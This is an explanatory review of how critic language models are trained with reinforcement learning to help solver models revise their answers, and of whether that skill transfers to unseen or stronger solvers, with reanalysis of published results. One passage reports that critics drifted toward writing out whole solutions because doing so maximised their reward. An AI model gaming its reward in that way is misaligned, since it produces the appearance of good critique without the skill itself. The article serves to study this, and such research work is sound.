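# Whether learned critique skill transfers to unfamiliar and stronger solver models

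## How is a critic trained to help a solver, and what would it mean for the skill to transfer?

In work on large language models, a critic is a model that reads a task and another model's attempt at it, then writes comments meant to help the other model do better. The solver is the model that makes the attempt and then revises it. This split is practical because only the critic needs training, and it can be far smaller than the solver. An early version, *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), trained a small critic to comment on the summaries and action plans of GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programming. By 2026 researchers were training critics for solvers that take many steps to search for evidence or move through simulated households.

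In all of this work, the critic is rewarded when one particular solver, its training solver, does better after reading its comments. A critic that scores well may have learned to find and explain errors, which should help any solver, or it may have learned what works on its training solver. Pairing the critic with an unseen solver, one that played no part in its training, tests which it learned. Transfer is how much more the trained critic improves an unseen solver's performance than an untrained critic does (the same starting model, prompted to critique but not trained to).

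### One cycle on a programming problem

The project page for Xie and colleagues' paper has a good small example. Someone writes whole numbers in a circle and marks each neighbouring pair E if the two are equal or N if they are not. Given only the letters, a program must decide whether any circle of numbers fits them. EEN, for instance, is impossible because the two Es force all three numbers to be the same, but the N requires the third to differ from the first.

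The solver's program starts with the number 1 and goes around the circle, copying the previous number at each E and adding one to it at each N. Then it checks the last number against the first. But the final step around the circle runs past the end and overwrites the first number with one that fits. The check therefore always passes, and the program answers YES to every input, including EEN.

The critic's response has three parts: an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. In the printed sample, it locates the error where the circle closes, recommends a union-find structure (a standard way of merging items into groups) and gives the verdict "Incorrect". A solver that follows this advice puts positions linked by E into the same group, then looks for any N between two members of the same group. On EEN it finds one and answers NO. A sandbox then runs the revised program against the problem's unit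 tests and returns 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

The critic's diagnosis is slightly wrong. It warns that the final check might fail because of earlier inconsistencies, when the real problem is that the check never fails. The score doesn't penalise this error because the critique is rewarded for the program the solver ends up with. A slightly wrong diagnosis with workable advice therefore scores higher than a perfect diagnosis that doesn't help the solver fix the program.

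### What the training maximises

Write x for the task, y′ for the first answer, c for the critique, y for the revised answer and R(y) for the test score. The solver is π, and the critic is Q with adjustable parameters θ. The objective that Xie and colleagues give then amounts to

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y'}\Big[\sum_{c} Q_\theta(c\mid x,y')\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x,y',c)\,R(y)\Big]$$

The critic reads a task and the solver's first answer and writes a critique, which the solver uses to revise its answer. The revision is scored by tests, and the score is averaged over many repetitions. Training adjusts only the critic's parameters, θ. The solver needs to exchange only text with the critic, so the method also suits commercial models whose parameters outsiders cannot access. Someone has to supply the tests, but the critiques don't need to be graded.

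The training signal for a critic is noisy because the space of possible critiques is huge, few of them lead to a successful revision, and the solver adds its own randomness. Xie and colleagues therefore trained their critic first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

### SFT, DPO and GRPO

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the critic learns to reproduce example critiques. Akyürek and colleagues used human-written examples where they had them. Xie and colleagues generated theirs by running the first answer against the tests, giving the outcome to a model as a hint, and having it write a critique. They then trained the critic to produce that critique without the hint. This taught the critic the format and how to tell working programs from broken ones, but by itself it hardly improved revisions. Akyürek and colleagues had already given a likely reason, which is that example critiques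 may be sound in general but not tailored to the solver that has to use them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from pairs. For a critic, a pair could be two critiques of the same answer, c⁺ being the one after which the solver did better and c⁻ the other. Training lowers the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{Q_\theta(c^+)}{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^+)}-\log\frac{Q_\theta(c^-)}{Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(c^-)}\right]\right)$$

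where σ is the logistic function, Q_ref is a frozen copy of the starting critic and β scales the comparison. The effect is to make c⁺ more probable relative to c⁻. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, apply the same loss to the solver instead, with its critique-guided revision as the preferred text and its first answer as the rejected one, so that it learns to write the better version straight away.

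*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use fixed pairs. In critic training, the critic writes several critiques of the same answer, the solver revises the answer once for each critique, and each critique receives the score of the revision it led to. A critique's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

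Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the program that always answers YES. The scores below are invented, but they follow from what the programs would do.

| Critique | Score, training solver | Advantage | Score, stronger solver | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group the positions linked by E, then check every N | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| The last step of the loop overwrites the first number | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
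| The program looks correct | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Read the input faster | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

One of the training solver's four revisions passes. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so the successful critique gets a normalized reward of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 and the others get −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The overwriting critique identifies the bug correctly but still fails. If a solver only stops the loop one step earlier, its program numbers the circle NNE as 1, 2, 3 and reports the circle as impossible, although 1, 2, 1 fits.

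The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives lopsided groups extra weight. In a group of four revisions, a lone success earns an advantage of +1.73, while each of two successes earns +1. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from the group.

### The solver enters twice

Writing out the steps of one cycle in order makes the solver's role easier to see:

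$$y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\qquad c\sim Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y'),\qquad y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,y',c)$$

The solver π writes the answers that the critic is trained on, and it also carries out the critic's advice. Training can fit the critic to π's answers or to the way π carries out advice.

A critic practises only on the mistakes its training solver makes. If that solver often mishandles the closing of a circle, the critic gets many chances to learn about circles. Xie and colleagues drew four first answers per problem to limit overfitting, which widens the range of errors, but all four still come from one solver. Solvers differ in how they go wrong. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) compared two solvers on questions that require web search. The smaller one, Qwen3-4B, tended to stop before it had enough evidence and gained most from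 advice on what to search for next. The larger one, Qwen3.8-27B, tended to keep searching after it had the answer and gained most when the critic told it to commit to an answer. The comparison is only descriptive, because the solvers chose when to ask for help, but it suggests how a critic could pick up a bad habit, such as recommending another search to every solver. The critic in this study did not do that, and although it had trained only with the smaller solver, it still told the larger one to stop and answer.

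The right-hand half of the table shows the other dependence, on what the solver can carry out. A stronger solver told that the loop overwrites the first number might notice that the whole numbering scheme is unsound and rewrite it. The advantage of the same critique would then rise from −0.58 to +1. A solver too weak to write a union-find would fail after all four critiques, and the critic would get no training signal from the group. So a critic may learn to spell out procedures for a solver that needs them, or to give terse hints to one that does not.

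Kim and colleagues measured this dependence on writing tasks, using models without any critic training. Language models scored the results on a ten-point scale. When the researchers held the task, first response and critique fixed but used a larger solver for the revision, the score for how fully the revision carried out the critique rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points, and the gain in quality grew by 0.3 to 0.6. When they kept the solver and used a larger critic, the critiques scored 0.1 to 0.3 points higher on their own, but the solver carried them out about as well as before, or slightly worse. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of a martial-arts story, covering its symbolism, the rival's part in the plot, the climax and the ending. The 8-billion-parameter solver adopted only scattered pieces and scored 3.50 for following the critique, compared with 8.75 when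 an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested local changes. The researchers picked this story to illustrate the point, so the averages are better evidence. They show that a critique's usefulness depends on the solver that receives it, but because the critics were untrained, they don't show whether training ties a critic to one solver.

Views on how large a solver must be to use critiques have changed. Akyürek and colleagues chose GPT-3 partly because earlier work had found that models below roughly 50 billion parameters could not understand and act on critiques. Three years later, Polezhaev and colleagues trained a critic with a 4-billion-parameter solver that clearly understood and acted on them.

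A critic that writes out the whole solution for the solver to copy largely escapes both dependencies. With pass-or-fail scoring, a correct solution that the solver always copies earns an expected reward of 1, which good advice cannot exceed. Polezhaev and colleagues saw their critics drift toward writing out solutions to mathematics problems after a few hundred training steps, and Xie and colleagues' prompt forbids direct solutions. Such a critic would help an unseen solver only as far as its own problem-solving ability allowed, which is not much if the solver is already better at solving problems. Any resulting gain would be weak evidence of skill at critique.

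### What can change from one solver to the next

An unseen solver can differ from the training solver in several ways, which may not affect a critic equally. A larger solver probably makes fewer elementary errors and can act on vaguer or more demanding advice, so the more likely problem is that the critic has nothing useful to add. A solver from another family, meaning a separate line of models with its own training data, might match the training solver's overall score but fail on different problems.

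The solver may also be the same model after further training. Kim and colleagues argue that this training removes old weaknesses, which makes some critiques redundant, and lets the solver use advice that was once too difficult. They therefore alternate between training the critic and training the solver. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also trains the two alongside each other.

A solver that acts over many steps changes the form of the problem. There may be no finished answer to comment on, only a history of searches, observations and half-completed plans. Polezhaev and colleagues stop the solver at a random step, have the critic write several pieces of advice on the history so far, and let the solver continue from the same point after each one. The reward for a piece of advice is the average final success over N continuations:

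$$R_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R(\tau^{(i,n)})$$

where τ is a complete run. They mostly used sixteen pieces of advice per stopping point and N = 1. The solver's influence on training is wider here, since every earlier choice it made is part of what the critic reads. It can grow wider still. In one variant the solver also decided, during training, when to consult the critic. The resulting critic did about as well in its own setting but carried over less consistently to other solvers and tasks, possibly because different solvers ask for help at different moments.

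Experiments often change several of these things at once. Xie and colleagues trained their critic with Qwen2.5-Coder and found that it also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model from another family.

### Why transfer matters

Much of the interest in transfer comes from the cost of training a critic. GRPO requires a new solver run for every critique in every group, and Polezhaev and colleagues' critics for question answering took about 2,000 training steps to level off. One machine with eight GPUs was enough for a 4-billion-parameter solver, but every run of a frontier model behind a paid API costs money, and the total may be more than a research group can afford. Researchers could instead train the critic with a cheap solver and use it with an expensive one, but this works only if the skill transfers.

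Solvers also go out of date, often within months. Xie and colleagues worked with Qwen2.5-Coder in 2025, and by October 2026 Polezhaev and colleagues were testing on Qwen3.8. A critic that works only with the solver it was trained with needs retraining each time the solver is replaced.

The remaining reason concerns oversight. If AI systems come to outperform the people and trusted models that check their work, less capable models will have to supervise or guide more capable ones, an arrangement called weak-to-strong oversight. Xie and colleagues present their critic's effect on GPT-4o as evidence that this can work. However, their critic was easier to train because unit tests showed which revisions were correct. People most want weak-to-strong oversight where no such tests exist, and there a critic's skill would have to transfer to harder tasks as well as to a stronger solver.

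## How can transfer be measured?

A critique can lead a solver to correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. A strong solver has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil, so the same critic can help a weak solver and harm a strong one, even if its critiques are equally good for both. To detect this, a study has to count corrected and spoiled answers separately.

### Fixes and breaks

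Let p be the share of problems the solver gets right at first. The fix rate f is the share of its wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate b is the share of its right answers that revision makes wrong. The score after revision consists of the right answers that survive plus the wrong ones that get fixed:

$$p'=p(1-b)+(1-p)f$$

Subtracting p gives the change in score:

$$p'-p=(1-p)f-pb$$

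Suppose a solver's starting score is p, and critiques lead it to correct a fraction f of its wrong answers and to change a fraction b of its right answers to wrong ones. Critiques help only if (1 − p)f is greater than pb, which means p must be below f/(f + b).

Suppose f is 6% and b is 12%. A solver that is right 10% of the time gains 5.4 points from fixes and loses 1.2 to breaks, a net gain of 4.2 points. A solver that is right 80% of the time gains 1.2 points from fixes and loses 9.6 to breaks, a net loss of 8.4 points. Fixes and breaks cancel out when the solver is right one third of the time.

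*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used an equivalent formula to study models that were asked the same question again, with no critique. On grade-school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B broke 8.3% of its right answers and fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, and its score rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo broke only 3.2% of its right answers, yet its score fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Its fix rate was about 7.5 times its break rate, but a solver that starts at 93.6% needs a ratio of almost 15 to keep its score from falling.

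The required ratio, p/(1 − p), rises steeply as the solver's initial accuracy, p, approaches 100%. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that it is 3 for a solver that starts at 75% and 19 for one that starts at 95%. A critic for a very strong solver must above all leave right answers alone, because at 95% a break rate above about 5.3% lowers accuracy even if revision fixes every wrong answer.

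Reitich also had two models exchange worked solutions, instead of critiques, on 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 scored 83.8% alone but 67.4% when given Mistral's solutions, as 32 wrong answers became right and 114 right answers became wrong. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when given Llama's solutions, as 263 wrong answers became right and 10 right answers became wrong.

If f and b stay constant over repeated rounds of revision, the score moves towards the break-even point, f/(f + b), from either side. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats this limit as the ceiling on what repeated self-correction can achieve. With f at 6% and b at 12%, the solver that started at 10% and the one that started at 80% would both end up near 33%.

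### Reading the figures in Xie and colleagues' paper

Xie and colleagues motivate their training method with a simulation based on the same two rates. The simulation is a Markov chain, so the chance that the next answer is right depends only on whether the current one is. The strong critic has a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 10%, and the weak critic has rates of 15% and 30%. The solver starts at 10% accuracy. By the formula, one round raises that to 36% with the strong critic and 20.5% with the weak one. The simulation then adds a classifier that picks the best answer from several rounds. The low starting point makes both critics look better. A solver that started at 80% would fall to 78% with the strong critic and 59% with the weak one.

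For each critic, the paper reports an "up" figure and a "down" figure, described as the percentages of wrong solutions corrected and of right solutions spoiled. The arithmetic works only if both are percentages of all problems. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% at first, and the trained critic's figures were 4.73 up and 0.85 down. Adding 4.73 and subtracting 0.85 gives 11.76%, the final score in the paper. The share of wrong solutions corrected is therefore 4.73/92.12, or 5.1%. The share of right solutions spoiled is 0.85/7.88, or 10.8%, almost thirteen times the reported 0.85%.

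The same conversion for GPT-4o gives a fix rate of 6.3% and a break rate of 12.4%, close to the rates in the worked example. The gain over GPT-4o's first answers was 2.42 points, compared with 3.88 for Qwen2.5-Coder. A smaller gain on a stronger solver is not, by itself, evidence that the critic suits it less well, because a stronger solver has more right answers to lose. GPT-4o started at 20.61%, so it had more than twice as many to lose as Qwen2.5-Coder. If both rates had stayed the same as with Qwen2.5-Coder, the gain would have been even smaller, at 1.9 points.

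### Why the rates do not stay fixed

The worked example applied the same fix and break rates to a solver at 10% and a solver at 80%, which is only a first approximation and can be badly wrong. Applying GPT-4o's CodeContests rates to MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises on which it starts at 77.67%, predicts a loss of about 8 points, but GPT-4o gained 0.16 points. On these easier problems, its fix rate was only 2.4%, but its break rate was just 0.5%.

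*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of code repair with GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found that whether a failed program recovers depends overwhelmingly on the problem. Reitich measured how this dependence affects predictions, using arithmetic problems with five levels of nesting. Fix and break rates pooled across the levels predicted new scores with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the test set contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

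Results conflict on whether stronger solvers fix a smaller share of their errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that the strongest, which was right 94% of the time, fixed only 16.7% of its errors, while the other two fixed 26.8% and 29.1%, perhaps because the few errors a strong solver makes are the hard ones. But on Yang and colleagues' mathematics problems, Llama3-70B started at 90.7% accuracy and fixed 48.1% of its errors, while Deepseek-67B started at 82.4% and fixed 3.7%. Yang and colleagues found that models from the same series behave alike. On the mathematics problems, the two Llama models fixed far more of their errors than the two Qwen2.5 models, but also changed more right answers to wrong ones.

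This matters for transfer because wording alone can affect how readily a solver changes its answers. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B to look for errors, its average fix rate over three tasks rose from 29% to 49%, but its break rate rose from 9% to 32%. A critic trained with a solver that rarely changes its answers might learn to push hard for changes, which could then cause a solver that changes more readily to abandon correct answers.

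A transfer study should therefore report f and b for every solver and task, because readers can't work them out from the scores before and after revision. In one earlier experiment that Reitich reanalysed, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after correcting itself. The drop could come from 8 breaks and no fixes, or from 17 breaks and 9 fixes.

### The retained share

A natural summary of transfer is the retained share, which is the gain from critic training on an unseen solver divided by the gain on the training solver. If s is the score after revision, then

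$$\text{retained share}=\frac{s_{\text{unseen}}^{\text{trained}}-s_{\text{unseen}}^{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{training}}^{\text{trained}}-s_{\text{training}}^{\text{untrained}}}$$

where the subscript names the solver and the superscript the critic. A value of 1 means that the whole gain carries over, and 0 means that none of it does. A negative value means that training made the critic worse for the unseen solver.

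In Xie and colleagues' CodeContests results, training the critic raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score after revision from 8.36% to 11.76%, a gain of 3.40 points. It raised GPT-4o's score from 20.24% to 23.03%, a gain of 2.79 points. The retained share, GPT-4o's gain divided by Qwen2.5-Coder's, is 82%. It would be 62% if the gains were measured from each solver's first answers instead of from its results with the untrained critic.

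The choice of unit affects the retained share even more, even with the same four scores. In relative terms, Qwen2.5-Coder improved by 41% and GPT-4o by 14%, so the retained share drops to 34%. But the trained critic removed 3.7% of the errors that remained with the untrained critic for Qwen2.5-Coder and 3.5% for GPT-4o, which makes the retained share 94%.

With more solvers, the choice of unit can reverse the ranking. In this invented example, each solver comes first on one measure:

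| Solver | With untrained critic | With trained critic | Gain in points | Relative gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 14% | 4 | **40%** | 4.4% |
| B | 50% | 56% | **6** | 12% | 12% |
| C | 90% | 93% | 3 | 3.3% | **30%** |

Relative gains favour weak solvers, because a small improvement is a large fraction of a low score. The share of errors removed favours strong solvers, because they make few errors. Gains in percentage points are the easiest to trace to wrong answers corrected and correct answers made wrong, but they mean little without the starting scores.

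Yang and colleagues tried to correct for the starting score by placing the revised score on a scale. If the solver gets a problem right with probability p, the scale runs from p², the chance that two independent attempts are both right, to 2p − p², the chance that at least one is. An unchanged score falls at the midpoint, 0.5. Llama3-8B scores 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.37. The scale makes sense for a solver working alone, but a critic that supplies information the solver lacks could push the revised score past the upper end.

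The retained share is also unstable when training brought little gain. On MBPP+, training brought gains of 1.01 points for Qwen2.5-Coder and 1.16 for GPT-4o. The retained share is therefore 115%, but the two gains differ by only 0.15 points.

### What to compare a trained critic with

A higher score after revision can have several causes that have nothing to do with transfer. Separating them takes five comparisons.

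| Compare the trained critic with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No critique, only the first answer | The whole effect of critique and revision |
| A second attempt without a critique | What the critique adds to trying again |
| The untrained critic | What training adds to the critique |
| A matched critic, trained with the solver under test | What training with a different solver costs |
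| Other uses of the same computing budget | Whether critique is worth its price |

Xie and colleagues did not include a second attempt without a critique. This matters because they generated first answers with some randomness and revisions with none, so a revision might score differently from the first answer even if the critique contributed nothing. Comparing the trained critic with the untrained one largely avoids this problem, since both sets of revisions were generated the same way.

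A second attempt can also break a working program. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when working alone and 100 when it also saw material from Mistral. Without the count from working alone, readers would attribute all 100 failures to Mistral's material.

A low retained share might mean that the critic suits the unseen solver badly, or that this solver is hard for any critic to help. Testing a matched critic on the same solver distinguishes between these explanations, but it requires the training run that transfer is supposed to avoid. Xie and colleagues did not train a critic with GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues did compare critics trained for different solvers by testing them on a single solver.

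*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of self-correction, distinguishes whether revision improves an answer from whether it beats other approaches. One round of critique requires generating an answer, a critique and a revision, but the solver could instead answer three times. If it is right 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the three is right, although something then has to pick out the right one. A fair comparison should count computation or money rather than the number of generations, since a call to a small critic may use far less of either than a call to a large solver.

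### Controls in a writing experiment

Kim and colleagues ran controlled experiments on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks scored by an automatic evaluator. They used one solver, Qwen3-8B, whose first drafts averaged 72.33. They changed only the feedback, keeping the drafts, revision instructions, generation settings and evaluator the same, and counted every revision.

| Feedback given to the solver | Change in score |
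|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every draft | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of another draft | +0.55 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

In Kim and colleagues' "no critique" condition, the solver makes a second attempt without a critique. This accounts for about a third of the final gain, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted as the critic's effect. The generic critique was a request for better correctness, clarity, relevance and overall quality. It did hardly better than no critique, so the benefit doesn't come merely from having some feedback to respond to.

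The mismatched critiques bear most directly on transfer. They came from the trained critic, so they had its usual style and kinds of advice, yet the solver did worse with them than with no critique at all. If the critic had only learned a few tips that always help Qwen3-8B, those tips should have kept much of their value when attached to the wrong draft. However, a critique of a different story also contains irrelevant details, and the harm from those could have hidden some benefit from the general tips. Still, the right critique beat the best of the three controls by 1.77 points, which is good evidence that the critic was tailoring its critiques to each draft.

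These controls don't measure transfer, because Kim and colleagues tested this critic with the same solver they had trained it for. They also don't isolate the effect of training. The only untrained critic in the comparison, gpt-oss-120B, brought a gain of 1.49 points, but it is a different and much larger model than the 8-billion-parameter one the trained critic started from.

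## Does a critic trained with one solver help a stronger solver revise its answers?

Akyürek and colleagues found that a small critic can help the much larger solver it was trained with, but this doesn't show that it would help a strong solver it had not trained with. They trained the critic on GPT-3's revisions and rewarded it according to how closely the wording of each revision matched a reference answer. On summaries, household plans and an artificial sorting task, the critic improved GPT-3's text-similarity scores by up to 10%, in relative terms, over other ways of generating critiques.

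Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023), in *REFINER*, came closer to that question by training a critic without a solver. They took correct equations for arithmetic word problems, corrupted them by changing a number or by changing or omitting an operator, and trained a small language model to describe the errors in set phrases such as "The operator in #0 is incorrect". Every solver is therefore new to this critic. With an unmodified GPT-3.5, one round of feedback raised the share of right answers on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, from 67.1% to 70.6%. On artificial logic puzzles the gain was 6.8 points.

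Part of these gains may come from giving GPT-3.5 a second attempt, because the baseline is GPT-3.5 without feedback. The critic is also limited to the kinds of error the researchers created, of which there were three for word problems. A solver may need training to use such terse feedback. When Paul and colleagues trained a small solver to use it, the solver's share of correct equations rose by 13.1 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 had fewer wrong equations to fix.

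### From Qwen2.5-Coder to GPT-4o

Xie and colleagues trained a critic on a real solver's revisions and then replaced the solver. The critic and its training solver both started as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The researchers chose this size after comparing untrained critics and solvers of several sizes. The training set contained 18,820 programming competition problems, after the researchers removed faulty problems and 47 that overlapped with the test benchmarks.

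In the imitation stage, the researchers used a template to turn a program's test results into a hint. The hint was to give brief praise if the program passed every test and to start over if it failed every test. If it failed only some, the hint gave an input with the expected and actual outputs. In the reinforcement stage, the researchers used GRPO with groups of eight critiques. They had first tried PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to predict the reward, but the predictions were unstable.

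On CodeContests, the training solver, Qwen2.5-Coder, improved its score only after the critic went through reinforcement learning. With a critic trained by imitation alone, the solver scored 8.36%, the same as with the untrained critic. It fixed more incorrect programs but also broke more correct ones, on 3.03% of all problems instead of 1.82%. Reinforcement learning cut that rate to 0.85% and raised the score to 11.76%. This matters for transfer because only the reinforcement stage uses the solver's revisions, so it is the stage most likely to fit the critic to Qwen2.5-Coder.

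GPT-4o still benefited. It gained 2.42 points after one round of critique and 4.84 points after five, reaching 25.45%. Qwen2.5-Coder, the training solver, reached 16.24% after five rounds. Later rounds helped less than the first. If the first round's fix and break rates had held, GPT-4o would have reached about 29% and Qwen2.5-Coder about 22%. Presumably the earlier rounds fix the easier errors, and the process also stops once the critic judges a program correct.

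Extra rounds improved GPT-4o's score only with the trained critic. The score fell from 20.61% to 19.52% after five rounds with the untrained critic, and was unchanged after five rounds in which GPT-4o critiqued its own programs. On these problems, critiques from a trained critic that was weaker at programming helped GPT-4o more than its own did.

Training the critic produced similar one-round gains for Qwen2.5-Coder (3.40 points) and GPT-4o (2.79 points), but it changed the fix and break rates more for Qwen2.5-Coder. Compared with the untrained critic, it doubled Qwen2.5-Coder's fix rate from 2.5% and more than halved its break rate from 23.1%. For GPT-4o, it raised the fix rate by about two fifths from 4.4% and cut the break rate by about a third from 18.8%. The overall gains are close only because GPT-4o started with more right answers that revision could break.

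### Programming benchmarks where GPT-4o had little or no lead

Xie and colleagues ran the same comparison on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, and on the basic exercises of MBPP+. In this table, the gain is the score with the trained critic minus the score with the untrained critic, after one round.

| Benchmark | First answers, Qwen2.5-Coder | First answers, GPT-4o | Gain, Qwen2.5-Coder | Gain, GPT-4o |
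|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.88% | 20.61% | +3.40 | +2.79 |
| LiveCodeBench | 30.54% | 32.32% | +1.07 | −1.97 |
| MBPP+ | 77.83% | 77.67% | +1.01 | +1.16 |
| Average | 38.75% | 43.53% | +1.82 | +0.66 |

GPT-4o's gain is 82% of Qwen2.5-Coder's on CodeContests, but only 36% when gains are averaged across the three benchmarks. After five rounds, the average gain is 2.12 points for GPT-4o and 4.47 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which raises the percentage to 47%.

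LiveCodeBench lowers the average. GPT-4o scored 33.39% there with the trained critic and 35.36% with the untrained one, though either critic was better than none. The trained critic did worse mostly because GPT-4o fixed fewer wrong answers with it, 2.14% of all problems compared with 3.93%. After five rounds, the trained critic was still behind, with GPT-4o scoring 34.11% compared with 35.54% with the untrained one.

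One possible cause is that the trained critic encourages large rewrites. On CodeContests, the similarity between first and revised programs averaged 0.313 with the trained critic and 0.482 with self-critique, on a scale where 1 means identical. On LiveCodeBench, 16.61% of the programs that Qwen2.5-Coder revised with the trained critic timed out, compared with 10.54% of its first programs.

A sample critique in the paper shows how a rewrite can slow a program down. The task was to count the stretches of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The solver's program counted each kind in one fast pass and added the two totals, so it counted some stretches twice. The critic identified the overlap but recommended nested loops that check every stretch, rather than subtracting the overlap from the total. The nested loops are correct but much slower on a long string. Slow programs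 can't be the whole explanation, though, because Qwen2.5-Coder had these timeouts and still gained on LiveCodeBench.

GPT-4o's loss on LiveCodeBench may also be partly due to chance. The published percentages are consistent with 112 problems run five times each, so the loss would be 11 runs out of 560. If every fix and break is treated as independent, that is about 1.6 standard errors. By the same method, the one-round gains on CodeContests are roughly 2.1 standard errors for GPT-4o and 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Coder, and GPT-4o's five-round gain is roughly 3.6. Five runs on the same problem are not independent, however, so the uncertainty may well be larger.

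The LiveCodeBench result is only weak evidence against the weak-to-strong claim, because the two solvers were similarly strong on that benchmark. Without critique, GPT-4o led Qwen2.5-Coder by less than two points on LiveCodeBench and was very slightly behind on MBPP+, so these benchmarks test whether the critic carries over to a solver of similar ability from another family. Only CodeContests, where GPT-4o solved 2.6 times as many problems, really tests whether a weaker model can guide a stronger one.

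So the LiveCodeBench loss is not evidence that GPT-4o was too strong for the critic. If the loss is not due to chance, it shows that training can make a critic worse at helping an unfamiliar solver, even one about as able as the training solver. The loss does not undermine the weak-to-strong claim, but that claim rests on one stronger solver and one set of 165 problems. The critic also picked the better of two GPT-4o answers 64.3% of the time on JudgeBench, but that benchmark tests a critic's verdicts, not whether its advice helps a solver revise.

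### A larger LLaMA solver, with a model as judge

Unit tests gave Xie and colleagues a cheap and reliable reward. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, used a judge model instead, which let them train critics for dialogue and summaries as well as for question answering, mathematics and programming. For each critique c of a first answer y′, the solver wrote M = 5 revisions. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each revision with the first answer, once in each order. The critique's utility is the average result:

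$$\mathrm{CU}(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{PS}(y_j,y')$$

PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the first answer. Training then moves the critic towards the distribution

$$Q^*(c)\propto Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)\,\exp\!\big(\mathrm{CU}(c)/\beta\big)$$

where Q_ref is the starting critic. The study used β = 0.1. Suppose the starting critic is equally likely to write two critiques, one with a utility of 0.9 and the other with a utility of 0.5. A perfectly trained critic would write the better one about 55 times as often, since e⁴ ≈ 55.

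Yu and colleagues trained five critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters using answers and revisions from four solvers: LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3 with 8 billion. They tested the critics with these solvers and LLaMA-3-70B, which was not used in training and gave the best first answers of the five solvers.

They also trained a second version of each critic with DPO on pairs of critiques of the same answer, from which Qwen2.5-72B had chosen the better one. The answers still came from the same solvers, but the reward did not depend on what the solvers did with the critiques. The table shows the average utility over the five critics, multiplied by 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. The first column of scores is for solvers that revised without a critique.

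| Solver | No critique | Untrained critic | Preference-trained critic | Revision-trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 58.7 | 64.6 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.4 | 72.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 72.2 | 69.7 | 70.6 | 80.1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 73.2 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA-3-70B (unseen) | 87.5 | 78.7 | 82.4 | 91.4 |

Training on revisions added 12.7 points for the unseen solver, about 130% of the average 9.7-point gain for the four training solvers. All five critics became more useful to LLaMA-3-70B, with gains of 9.7 to 18.9 points.

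This gain is less impressive when compared with the first column, where LLaMA-3-70B scored 87.5 after revising with no critique. Untrained critics lowered its score to 78.7, so most of the gain from training came from avoiding the harm that untrained critiques did. Compared with no critique, a trained critic added only 3.9 points for LLaMA-3-70B, but 13.7 for LLaMA-2-7B. A solver that already scores 87.5 out of 100 has little room to improve, but GPT-4's ten-point quality ratings also show a modest benefit, with LLaMA-3-70B's revisions averaging 7.05 with a trained critic and 6.78 without a critique.

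LLaMA-3-70B was also fairly similar to the training solvers, which included an older model of the same size and a smaller model of the same generation. The study tested only one unseen solver and had no critic trained on a single solver for comparison, so the results can't show whether training on a mixture of solvers helped.

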